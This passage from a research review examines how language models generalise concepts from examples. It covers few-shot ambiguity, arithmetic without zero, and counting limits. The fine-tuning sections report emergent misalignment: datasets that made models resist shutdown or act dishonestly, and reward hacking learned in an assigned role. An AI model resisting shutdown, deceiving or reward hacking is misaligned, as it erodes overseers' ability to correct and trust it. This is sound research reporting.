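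In the sports task, both models were more accurate with two identifying examples than with eight ambiguous ones. Increasing the number of ambiguous examples from two to eight barely improved the smaller model's accuracy and lowered the larger model's. In the task about people, the results matched the theory less closely. Identifying examples still worked better than ambiguous ones, but adding more of them didn't widen the gap, and it lowered the larger model's accuracy.

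Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Each set of examples came from a pool of only ten pairs, and the two pools contained different pairs. The identifying sports may have helped because they resembled the right answers in the test, apart from any effect of excluding rival rules.

A second experiment with small networks avoids this problem. Each task was to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 17. The inputs 0 and 0 can't distinguish the tasks because all three give 0, but 5 and 3 can because the answers are 8, 2 and 15. When every example distinguished the three tasks, the networks' error fell from 50 per cent after one example to 1.4 per cent after 16 and 0.3 per cent after 64.

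When only a quarter of the examples were useful, the error after 64 examples was 4.8 per cent. Those prompts contained about 16 useful examples each, so an ideal learner should have done as well as with 16 useful examples alone. The networks did somewhat worse, which suggests that adding uninformative examples to a prompt can slightly increase the error.

### When fine-tuning teaches something much broader

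In the experiments so far, the rival concepts applied to the same kind of case, such as a review or a country. Fine-tuning examples can also leave a concept's scope unclear. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about birds, with answers that use nineteenth-century names. The answers fit "use old names for birds" and "answer as if it were the nineteenth century" equally well. A question about the latest inventions would show which concept the model had adopted.

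When examples fit both a narrow concept and a broader one, a model can adopt the broader one. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025, when training on outdated bird names led a model to respond as though it were living in the nineteenth century. In an earlier study by the same group, training on computer code with security flaws made models behave badly on matters unrelated to code, which the group called emergent misalignment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes both results.

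Both results are consistent with Bayes' rule. A nineteenth-century writer would use the old bird names too, so the examples don't count against the broader concept, and which concept the model adopts depends on the prior. In the text a model learns from, old bird names also tend to appear alongside the other opinions and expressions of their time.

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (not the group that studied off-by-one addition) searched for more by computer. They chose eight behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona, resisting shutdown and acting distressed. For each behaviour they generated sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each set, and asked it 75 to 96 test questions, most of which didn't mention the behaviour. One of their methods used a language model to write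 each dataset from a short description, and repeatedly altered the most successful descriptions.

Researchers collected 6,575 datasets that made the intended behaviour more common. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, and another language model rated it as natural as real training data. A model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the effects weren't limited to Qwen3-1.7B, since 72 per cent of the datasets also produced the behaviour in all five other models tested.

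People are poor at predicting these effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. In 63 per cent of cases they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guesses would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed at counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for random guesses.

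These datasets came from a deliberate search, so their number doesn't indicate how often ordinary training data has such effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. But the problem does arise in practice. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

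Some of these effects may not involve a new concept. About two thirds of the datasets in the human study made the model more likely to resist shutdown. The researchers think fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often declined with a stock refusal. If so, the model became less likely to refuse without inferring anything from the examples.

### Why the broad concept wins

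The most common explanation is that the examples select a persona, a consistent way of behaving that the model already knows from pretraining. This resembles the selection account of in-context learning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the first study referred only vaguely to a "malicious persona", and later researchers looked for it in the activations. They subtracted a model's activations under a prompt to be kind from those under a prompt to be evil, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts the model in the resulting direction. Others found that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, so the broad concept may have the higher prior.

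Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer further evidence that the prior matters. A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question badly and another well. Zhang and colleagues could predict which questions would go wrong from the activations those questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning. They also varied the order and pace of training, but didn't find a convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

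How far a persona spreads also seems to follow a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trained persona, such as flattery, inside and outside the subject area of the training data. When the two rates were put through a standard transformation and plotted against each other, the points for different families of models lay close to a straight line. A developer who knew the line could estimate the rate outside the subject area from the rate inside it, although the line doesn't explain why the persona spreads.

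How far a behaviour spreads can depend on the role a model plays while learning it. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model in reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) while a prompt assigned it a role such as "Competitor". Their measure of how far the behaviour stayed within that role was 34.6 points, but it dropped to 2.0 when they had first trained the model to write in that role as it normally would. The measure dropped in all nine conditions they tried, by varying amounts. A model seems to apply what it learns in its ordinary role everywhere, but to tie what it learns in an unusual role partly to that role.

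### Showing and telling

A developer could try to prevent misunderstandings by stating the rule in the training data. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested what happens when a stated rule and the examples conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gives advice about broken objects, such as a chair, but refuses to give it about body parts, such as an infected ear. They left some body parts out of the conversations. For some of these, they added statements that the assistant should give advice, phrased in up to 200 ways.

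The examples suggest the rule "refuse all medical questions", but the statements make an exception for questions about body parts. After training on the examples alone, the model typically gave "Sure" a 1 per cent probability of being the first word of its answer to such a question. Adding the statements raised the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by 0.58 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. That would raise 1 per cent to a little under 2, though Meinke and Evans give 3 per cent. On either figure, the model still refused nearly every time.

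A second experiment gave several models examples about teachers. Four out of five teachers from European countries were men and four out of five from African countries were women, or the reverse. The statements that followed were about a country missing from the examples, for instance that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The shift was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 for the largest, which has over 400 times as many weights. It was 1.46 for Llama-2 7B, enough to raise a probability from 20 to about 52 per cent.

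The statements still had some effect when the researchers asked about a capital city instead of the country, or when the statements used "women" and the answer had to be "Female", so the models weren't just matching words. But a model whose answers fully reflected the statements would have output "Female" about 90 per cent of the time, and every model did so far less often.

Stating the rule worked much better in a prompt than in fine-tuning. In a prompt, an instruction moved text-davinci-002 by 24 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models, but it fits the earlier finding that a model can use a sentence in its prompt in ways that it can't after being fine-tuned on it. If a developer fine-tunes a model on both a rule and examples, the rule may therefore not override the examples. Newer models may give more weight to stated rules, but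 these experiments are too old to show whether they do.

### Moral concepts

Anyone can say whether 41 is odd, but people often disagree about the cases that would show which concept a moral word refers to. Suppose the examples of "wrong" are stealing a bicycle, cheating a customer and lying to get a job. All three fit both "harms someone" and "breaks a rule that others rely on". Breaking a promise to a friend who has since died would distinguish the two concepts, because it breaks a rule but arguably harms nobody. People who agree that all three examples are wrong may well disagree about whether breaking the promise is.

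Researchers can still calculate an h-accuracy for each hypothesis to see which one a model prefers. But whoever disambiguates the prompt by adding the broken promise as a labeled example is taking a side in the moral argument rather than clarifying the request. The model's answers to similar cases may follow that label.

*Communicating concepts in value learning*, a forum post on teaching human values to machines, raises the further concern that labelled examples will end up specifying "stuff that humans can be convinced is good" instead of what is good. These two concepts differ when the people who supply the labels are mistaken. More examples from the same people won't help, because their mistaken labels are evidence for the first concept and against the second.

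The post favors a learner that needs only a few labelled examples and picks up the rest by observing the world, as people do. One reader objected with a hypothetical case. Suppose we show a very capable machine millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones, then ask it for another good one. It might produce a burrito with a tiny self-copying robot inside. This burrito would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, because no example of either kind contained a robot. The examples cover only things that people and nature have been able to make so far, and the machine can make others.

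The reply was that a learner with a good general understanding of the world might already have a concept like "safe to eat", which the examples could then pick out. But scans of burritos alone might not be enough to form that concept, according to the reply, and the learner should also see what happens to people who eat them. On this view, the examples are enough mainly because of what the learner already knows, as when three numbers are enough to convey "odd". *Concept Extrapolation*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, argues that training data is always insufficient and that a safe system must be able to extend its concepts well beyond it. The original concept may not make much sense in the new situation, so it can be unclear what a correct extension would be.

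Children acquire moral concepts from limited evidence. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) built a computational model of how they might do this from sparse, unreliable observations of how a few people make moral decisions. The learner tries to align its values with other people's and to make its moral theory consistent with its own attachments and feelings. It can then judge situations it has never observed and people it has never met. In the model, values can also change significantly within a few generations, so learners who start from their parents' example may end up with a different concept of what is right.

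## Training networks on examples of arithmetic and counting

Nobody has a full record of the data used to pretrain a large language model, so some researchers train smaller networks and choose every example of arithmetic or counting themselves. They can then leave out some of the cases a concept covers, such as one digit or all counts above 50, and test whether the network handles those cases correctly.

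### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems that left out the number zero. Each of the 10,000 problems added or subtracted two to four single digits, as in 4+9−8+8=13. None had 0 to the left of the equals sign or as its whole answer. Answers such as 10 and 20 remained, and each digit was a separate token, so the networks did see the symbol 0, but only after another digit. The test problems were sums such as 2+6+0 and 3−3.

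The main network had 124 million weights, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. One version was not pretrained, one was pretrained on ordinary web text, and one was pretrained on web text without mathematics. To make the last of these, the researchers turned numerals into words ("100%" became "one hundred percent") and discarded documents that still contained symbols such as + or =. Less than half of the documents remained. This removed arithmetic notation but not number words, so the network had probably read the word "zero" and had certainly read the word "nothing".

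None of the versions generalised to zero. They learned to solve new problems without zero, but their accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving over 50,000 training steps. A much smaller network, with 800,000 weights, failed in the same way.

The failure is less surprising than it may sound, because the training problems show that 5+5 is 10 but fit any meaning of 0 on its own, including ten. A person might work out that 0 means none, since 10 is one ten and no units, but they would already need the idea of a number for none and would only be connecting it with the symbol.

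Zeng and colleagues then added between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero to the training data. They call these few-shot examples, although they aren't in a prompt. With 64 of them, the network pretrained on text without mathematics got more than 60 per cent of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent.

The network without pretraining also improved, but it needed more examples. The researchers estimated how many examples it would need to match each of the pretrained network's scores. On average, the pretrained network needed 48.5 per cent fewer examples (95 per cent interval 41 to 56, from five training runs).

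Zeng and colleagues see this as support for the idea, found in Carey's account of bootstrapping, that language helps people form new number concepts. That may be right, but they compared pretraining on English only with no pretraining. A network pretrained on sheet music might also start with useful abilities, such as comparing one token with another. They also did not test whether the network was drawing on a concept like "nothing".

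### Why the middle digits were easier

To find out whether zero is unusual, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each digit from 1 to 9 in turn. The network did best on 4, 5 and 6 and worst on 0, 1 and 9. In base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7, it did best on 4 and 5 and worst on 0, 1 and 7.

The network may interpolate, working out an unfamiliar digit from the digits on either side. There are digits on both sides of 5, but only on one side of 0 or 9. Initial evidence comes from comparing the vectors the network uses for digits. The vector for an unfamiliar middle digit was similar to those of several other digits, while the vector for an unfamiliar 0 or 9 was similar to fewer.

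The errors also fit this idea. For instance, when 5 was missing from training, 80 per cent of the network's wrong answers to problems containing 5 would have been right if 5 had meant 6. The table gives the most common substitutions for some of the digits, based on one training run per digit.

| Digit left out | Digit the network treated it as | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 5 | 41% and 35% |
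| 1 | 3 or 2 | 59% and 22% |
| 3 | 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 6 | 89% |
| 9 | 6 or 5 | 53% and 37% |

When the network got a middle digit wrong, it was usually off by one, but it treated 0 and 9 as if they were several places nearer the middle. It was better at computing zero than at interpreting it. When the right answer was 0, 59 per cent of its wrong answers were −1.

Carrying may also contribute to the difficulty, because 9 is the last digit before a column carries. In base 8 the difficulty moved from 9 to 7, but this fits both explanations, since 7 is the last digit before a carry and also the end of the range. Either way, zero looks less special than it did in the first experiment, because 1 and 9 were also in the hardest group.

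### The same test with larger models

Zeng and colleagues also tried two open models with about a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B. Both models' training data already included plenty of arithmetic, so the researchers replaced every digit and sign with a new token with a random starting vector. These models did no better on zero than the smaller ones.

This doesn't show that the larger models lacked the concept of zero. A model could have the concept and still have no basis for linking the new token to it, because the training problems don't determine what the token refers to.

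Networks can also fail because a token is new to them. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B" and then replaced the letters with tokens that had never occurred in training. The networks failed, partly because they had learned never to output the new tokens. Training had also pushed those tokens' vectors together until they were almost identical.

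Google's Gemma 3 1B has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the model on puzzles written with these tokens, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy, compared with fewer than 500 when the puzzles used ordinary adjectives or letters.

Only part of this applies to the zero study, where the new tokens started with distinct vectors and the other digits got plenty of training. But no training answer began with 0, so the networks may well have learned never to begin an answer with it, which would help explain why they so often gave −1 instead.

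### Counting past fifty

A network that is learning to count has more to go on, because the examples show the same step again and again. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, gave networks a row of identical letters and trained them to output a running count:

```
Input:    a  a  a  a  a  ...
Output:   1  2  3  4  5  ...
```

The training rows had 50 letters and the test rows had 100, and the test score covered only counts above 50. A network can't answer 51 if it has never learned to use that token, so Chang and Bisk also had to teach it the numbers from 51 to 100. They first added the numbers from 1 to 100, listed in order, to the training data. The transformers learned to recite the list perfectly but scored zero on counting past 50.

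In one experiment, each training row began with a number and the network counted on from it, so 45 followed by three letters gave 46, 47 and 48. The network practised every number up to 100 this way, although no training row had more than 50 letters. In an easier version, the network learned to count one letter up to 100 and another only up to 50. Transformers with suitable settings then counted the second letter up to 100 as well. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found similar transfer between related tasks.

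Two further versions test the network on longer rows than it saw in training, but no count goes above ten, so it doesn't need any new numbers. In one, the count starts again after every ten letters, like Jan's number list in the story of the twins. In the other, the row mixes ten different letters and the network counts each one separately.

Chang and Bisk tested transformers that used five different ways of representing position, along with two older and three newer recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates an internal state at each step. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer networks on sequences longer than those in training, using the best of five training runs.

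| Network | Count on from a number | Start again after ten | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Transformer, sine waves | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned positions | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, one number for position | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 85% |
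| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Mamba | 98% | 17% | 97% |
| RWKV | 94% | 13% | 100% |

The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, was the only network to get everything right, and it needed only one layer. It is well suited to counting because each new letter changes its state in the same way, like adding one. In an earlier study, *What they do when in doubt* (2020), LSTM-based networks learned to count from a single training example. Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer recurrent networks did worse because they update their state in a simpler way, which makes training faster.

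The best of five runs can overstate how well a network performs. For counting on from a number, the median score was 97 per cent for the rotary transformer, but 52 per cent for Mamba and 31 per cent for the transformer that represents position with one number. Networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore learn different rules depending on their random starting weights.

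Even the rotary transformer probably hadn't learned a general rule for adding one. After training on 50 letters, it scored 99 per cent on rows of 100 but only 22 per cent on rows of 200. After training on 25 letters, it scored 11 per cent on rows of 200.

### Position encodings as an inductive bias

Attention doesn't by itself account for the order of tokens, so designers usually add a position encoding. Some encodings add information about position to each token's vector. Chang and Bisk tried three of these: fixed sine waves, a learned vector for each position, and a single number. Rotary encoding, which is common in current language models, instead changes how much attention one token gives another, depending on the distance between them.

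This difference explains much of the table. Attention heads average information from the tokens' vectors, so if a row repeats one letter and the vectors don't include positions, the average is the same after three letters as after thirty. Rotary encoding changes the weights, but a weighted average of identical vectors doesn't depend on the weights. Transformers with rotary encoding or no position encoding therefore couldn't learn to start again after ten, even on the training rows.

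A distinct token at the start of the row helps a transformer count, because the token's share of an equal average over the row shrinks as the row gets longer, from a half to a third to a quarter. When Chang and Bisk added one, both kinds of transformer learned the training rows perfectly, but on longer rows they scored only 9 per cent with no position encoding and 42 per cent with rotary encoding.

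Sine waves and learned positions suit this task much better. Inside these networks, positions 3, 13 and 23 had similar vectors, and so did other positions with the same last digit. The network can then get the count from the last digits of two positions, those of the current letter and of the first letter. (It can't use the current position alone, because Chang and Bisk numbered each row from a random starting point, so that the network would get practice with every position.)

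To keep separate counts, the network should attend to letters by their identity and ignore their position. This is easy with no position encoding, and two layers were enough for 94 per cent accuracy. Rotary encoding tends to favour recent tokens, and Chang and Bisk think the network can't easily unlearn this.

A position encoding thus makes some rules easier to learn than others, before the network has seen any examples. No encoding is best for every task. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained transformers to repeat the token from three places earlier, using rows of up to 16 tokens. On rows of 48, the version with rotary encoding still made no errors, while the version with learned positions fell to 37 per cent accuracy. This task depends only on the distance between two tokens, which rotary encoding represents.

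Designers can also build a bias for a particular task into a network. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) reports that rotary encodings with suitable periods generalise to longer inputs on tasks that depend on remainders. *Rational Transductors* (2026) added a recurrent state to a transformer that counted in cycles of five. The modified transformer kept 99 per cent accuracy on rows 25 times as long as those in training, while an ordinary transformer fell to chance, about 20 per cent.

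### When a transformer can count exactly

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied what a transformer needs to count exactly in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* In their main task, the network gets a sequence such as "a a b b a c c d a" and must output the number of times the last token occurs, here four.

Their simplest method gives each kind of token its own dimension:

```
a = (1, 0, 0, 0)      c = (0, 0, 1, 0)
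b = (0, 1, 0, 0)      d = (0, 0, 0, 1)

average of the nine tokens = (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9)
```

One attention head that attends equally to every token can compute this average. Multiplying the average by nine, the length of the row, gives the four counts, and the neurons then select the count for the last token. The network needs some information about the length, because writing the whole row twice would double the counts without changing the average.

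This method needs at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. With fewer, the vectors for different tokens overlap, and a count of the a's also includes some of the b's and c's. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if there are at least twice as many kinds of token as dimensions, the error on some rows grows at least in proportion to the square root of the row's length.

A different method needs far fewer dimensions, roughly the logarithm of the number of kinds of token. The last token attends only to tokens of its own kind. If there are four such tokens, each gets a quarter of the attention, and the neurons must turn 1/4 into 4. This is harder for large counts, because 1/1000 and 1/1001 differ by only about a millionth. The number of neurons must grow in proportion to the length of the row, so a network of fixed size can use this method only on rows up to some length.

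Small transformers made larger counting errors as researchers added more kinds of token, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. More dimensions, layers and attention heads delayed this but did not prevent it. Networks trained on rows of 50 tokens also made much larger errors as soon as the rows got longer.

But a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failures that Chang and Bisk found. Their transformers had 1,024 dimensions and needed only about a hundred different tokens, which left plenty of room for an exact count. Training still often didn't find a way of counting that worked on longer rows.

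### Which concepts carry over to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) predicts that transformers can learn a task from short inputs and then do it on longer ones if a C-RASP program can solve the task. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts.

Such a program exists for checking whether a string has more a's than b's, but not for checking whether its number of a's is even. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that transformers can represent tasks without such a program, but need more or larger weights as the inputs grow. Training tends to find simpler solutions, which fail on longer inputs.

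Transformers trained on short inputs fail at "an even number of a's, up to 50", which seemed to contradict the theory because a program for this concept exists. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by how many examples each concept may need. The program for even numbers up to 50 is long because it has to handle the numbers one by one, whereas "more than 50 a's" needs only one comparison. As the limit rises, the number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially for the even numbers but much more slowly for the threshold. These are upper bounds, so training might need fewer examples, but transformers did generalise much better on the threshold.

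Such a guarantee can't always be calculated. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for C-RASP programs with two layers of counting, no algorithm can calculate from a program's size how long the training inputs must be. This resembles Gold's result that a learner generally can't tell when it has seen enough examples. If the network stores its numbers with a fixed precision, as real computers do, a guarantee exists, but the necessary length can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

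### Learning quus from short sums

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, Yuhang He and Si Wu (2026) propose a design for which a limited set of examples can settle the rule. In column addition, for example, only the two digits and a possible carried 1 matter in each column, which makes 10 × 10 × 2, or 200, situations. Someone who considers nothing else and gets all 200 right will add numbers of any length correctly. To compute quus, they would also have to consider how large the numbers are.

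He and Wu built a network whose memory tracks position. The part that chooses the answers can only retrieve what the network stored the last time its memory was in a matching state, and can't read the position itself. They prove that examples up to some finite length fix the rule for such a learner, within the limits of its memory. If a learner does read its position, another learner could always match its answers on all the training inputs but differ on some longer input.

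They trained LSTMs, transformers and their own network on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 500. Among the training runs that mastered the short inputs, 27 of 30 generalised to longer ones with their own network, compared with 12 of 19 with the LSTM and none of 19 with the transformer. The LSTM succeeded only on tasks that, unlike reversing a string or adding binary numbers, need no growing memory.

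Even with a suitable structure, the new network could also learn a version of quus if its training examples were too short. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it had learned a rule that agreed with addition on those sums but differed from it on longer ones. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, it correctly added pairs of 100-digit binary numbers at least 99 per cent of the time.

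He and Wu present their theorem as an answer to both Goodman and Kripke. It answers Goodman's question about how this learner will continue a pattern, but only because the learner's designers restricted what it can read, and that restriction is an inductive bias. The theorem doesn't answer Kripke's question about what makes an output a mistake.

### Structure, examples or size

Small size is the least convincing explanation for most of these failures. A one-layer LSTM counted better than four-layer transformers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. But size matters in some cases, such as counting many kinds of token, and four-layer transformers often counted better than one-layer ones.

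The network failed on zero mainly because it lacked relevant examples, and another 10,000 problems without zero would not have established what the symbol means. After 64 examples of zero, the same network solved most of the problems, so it was large enough and could represent what it needed.

The counting failures are better evidence of missing structure. In every training row, each additional letter raises the count by one. An LSTM continues this pattern, but most of the transformers do not. Training on rows of 100 letters would probably have taught the transformers to count to 100, but they could still have failed at 101.

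All these networks were small, and most had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such steps, or much larger models, might change the results for zero, but they haven't tested either.

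## How far large language models can count

Large language models were trained on far more text about counting than the small networks that researchers trained on rows of letters. They can explain how to count and write a short program to do it. But when asked to count a long enough row of identical letters, they get the total wrong, often at well under a hundred letters. They may lack the concept of counting, or they may have it but lose track of their position in the row.

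### A test with rows of identical letters

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, introduced a test they call Stable Counting Capacity. The model gets a prompt like this one and must answer with a single whole number, without running code or using other tools:

```
How many "a" are in this sequence?
a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a
```

The task needs no knowledge beyond counting, and nothing in the row shows how far along one is.

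The test begins with 16 rows of letters, each with a random length within 20 per cent of 32. If the model's average error is less than 5 per cent of 32, the test moves on to rows of about 64 letters, then 128, and so on. After the first failure, it tries lengths in between to narrow down the limit. Because the lengths vary, a model is unlikely to pass by giving the same estimate every time. The researchers put the chance of passing by guessing at about 0.025 per cent.

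All 126 language model variants tested had a counting limit far below the amount of text they could take in. The 5 per cent rule allows small mistakes, so a model's capacity could be higher than the number it can count to exactly. For example, a model that was always one letter out on rows of 32 would have an error of about 3 per cent and would pass.

A revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), accepts only exact answers. Each model counts one row of every length from one upwards, and its capacity is the length at which it goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. The revision covers 205 models, some as recent as August 2026. The table gives the capacities of several models that can answer with or without reasoning (writing out their steps first).

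| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352, Claude Fable 5 317 and Grok 4.6 226. Repeating the test on the same model can change its result by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences between models mean little.

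Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622, but Opus 4.7 reached only 158. This may be partly because some models didn't follow the instruction to give only a number. More than a third of Opus 4.6's replies contained something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6, even with reasoning off, often wrote out its counting in prose. When Dai and Fan limited its replies to 128 tokens, its capacity was between 39 and 65, compared with at least 320 when it could finish. But this can't fully explain the results, because Opus 4.1 gave a bare number about 95 per cent of the time and still reached 580.

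### Losing count all at once

Models usually go from reliable to unreliable over a short range of lengths. Claude Fable 5 was right at nearly every length up to 317, but by about 345 it was right less than a fifth of the time. In the May tests, the wrong answers were often round numbers such as 1,000 or 2,000, and the most common wrong answer was 500. About 5 per cent of all replies did not contain a valid single number. Some of these were blank, and others repeated the prompt.

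Dai and Fan argue that if a model had only an approximate sense of quantity, its errors would grow gradually with the length of the row. They take the sudden collapse as evidence that the model was keeping an exact count and then lost it.

But some wrong answers still contain most of the count. On rows beyond Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan also asked it for only the last digit, and it was right in 233 of 240 tests, on rows of up to 479 letters. The model evidently lost a hundred and kept the rest, perhaps by skipping the hundred in the reasoning it writes before answering.

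How far some models can count depends on the symbols and separators used. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the capacity fell from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did equally well with both. The number of tokens in the row explains little of this. The researchers concluded in May that the models have no single abstract counter that works for every symbol, which seems right for some models. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats for only 6 per cent.

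### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero. This was despite reasoning giving models room to write down a running total, and the typical model using 224 times as many tokens. A few models changed a great deal, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which went from 12 to at least 70.

Their explanation is that a note like "40 so far" is useful only if the model can find the fortieth letter again, and identical letters give it nothing to look for. A person would make a pencil mark. The models often copied out the row and numbered the letters in their own copy, which might stop at a round number or run past the true end. In 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the final answer didn't even follow from the written reasoning. (That text may be an incomplete record of how the model got its answer.)

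Models can carry out many more steps when each step has its own label. Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count at 89, could follow a shuffled chain of about 300 links, in which each word points to the next. GPT-5.6 Terra has a counting capacity of 115 but worked through 320 steps of a simple four-state machine with 97 per cent accuracy. The May paper concluded from the counting failures that language models don't follow rules reliably over many steps. These later results suggest that its conclusion was too broad, and that models struggle mainly with steps that look alike.

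When asked only to copy the row exactly, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded up to 448 letters and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420. Beyond that, Gemini left out whole blocks of letters and Claude added extra ones. So at least part of the difficulty in counting is keeping track of position in the row, which is separate from knowing which number comes next.

### Looking for the count inside Gemma 3

For the May paper, Dai and Fan studied the open model Gemma 3 27B. It first miscounted at 27 letters. Slightly beyond that, it answered 60 for many different lengths, and at greater lengths it answered 100.

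Researchers looked for the count in the model's activations just before the answer, using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to activations to predict some quantity. At layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, the probe's output rose in a straight line with the true count until the input reached the length at which the model began to answer incorrectly.

They then used activation patching to find out where the model uses the count. While the model processed a row of ten letters, they replaced some of its activations with those from rows of 1 to 26 letters. Replacing the activations at all the letters changed the answer most around layer 31 of 62. Replacing only those at the last token before the answer had an effect only in late layers, around layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up the count along the row and move it to the end of the prompt in later layers.

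To fit the activations from 26 letters onto ten, the researchers had to average between neighbours, so the result shows that the series as a whole carries the count, but not how the model gets from one letter to the next. Correcting the probe's count in rows where the model had failed didn't reliably produce right answers, so the model must depend on more than the probe detects.

Dai and Fan concluded that models count with "a finite number of count-like internal states", much as a person counts on their fingers, and guess when those states run out.

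Their revised paper studied six other open models and found less clear-cut results. In early layers, a probe's output kept rising with the true count past the point where the model failed, though in five of the models it rose at only about a third to a half of its earlier rate. In the last layer, the output fell as the count rose. The probe could no longer read an exact count from any layer, but some information about quantity remained after the models stopped answering correctly. The revision's abstract and discussion no longer state the conclusion about finite states.

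The revision also describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the step from one number to the next. Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve letters of a row with those from a row of a different length, then added more letters. If the replaced activations encode a count of 20 and five letters follow, a model that counts on from there should answer 25, however many letters the text contains. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18.

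Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found something similar in lists of one to nine fruits. They moved the activations for up to three items from one list into another. If a list of six receives the activations for two items from a list of five and the count continues from there, the answer should be 5 + 6 − 2, or 9. When two items were moved and the question came before the list, Qwen2.5 gave the continued count an average probability of 82 per cent, and Llama 3 gave it 70 per cent. When the question came after the list, these figures fell to 10 per cent and zero, perhaps because nothing before the question indicated that the items were to be counted.

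### Commas as a shortcut

In an ordinary list, the number of items always equals the number of commas plus one. To separate the two counts, Hasani and colleagues removed or repeated commas in lists of a single repeated fruit, with the question at the end.

| Commas in the list | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 94% |
| Some repeated | 8% | 56% |
| Some removed | 56% | 8% |
| All removed | 97% | 19% |

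Qwen2.5 counted the fruits well without commas, but extra commas made its answers much less accurate. It seems to rely on commas when they are present and to use another method otherwise. Llama 3 relied on commas more heavily. Both models are fairly small, with seven or eight billion weights. The results show that a high score on ordinary lists can come partly from counting commas instead of items.

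### Counts that don't reach the answer

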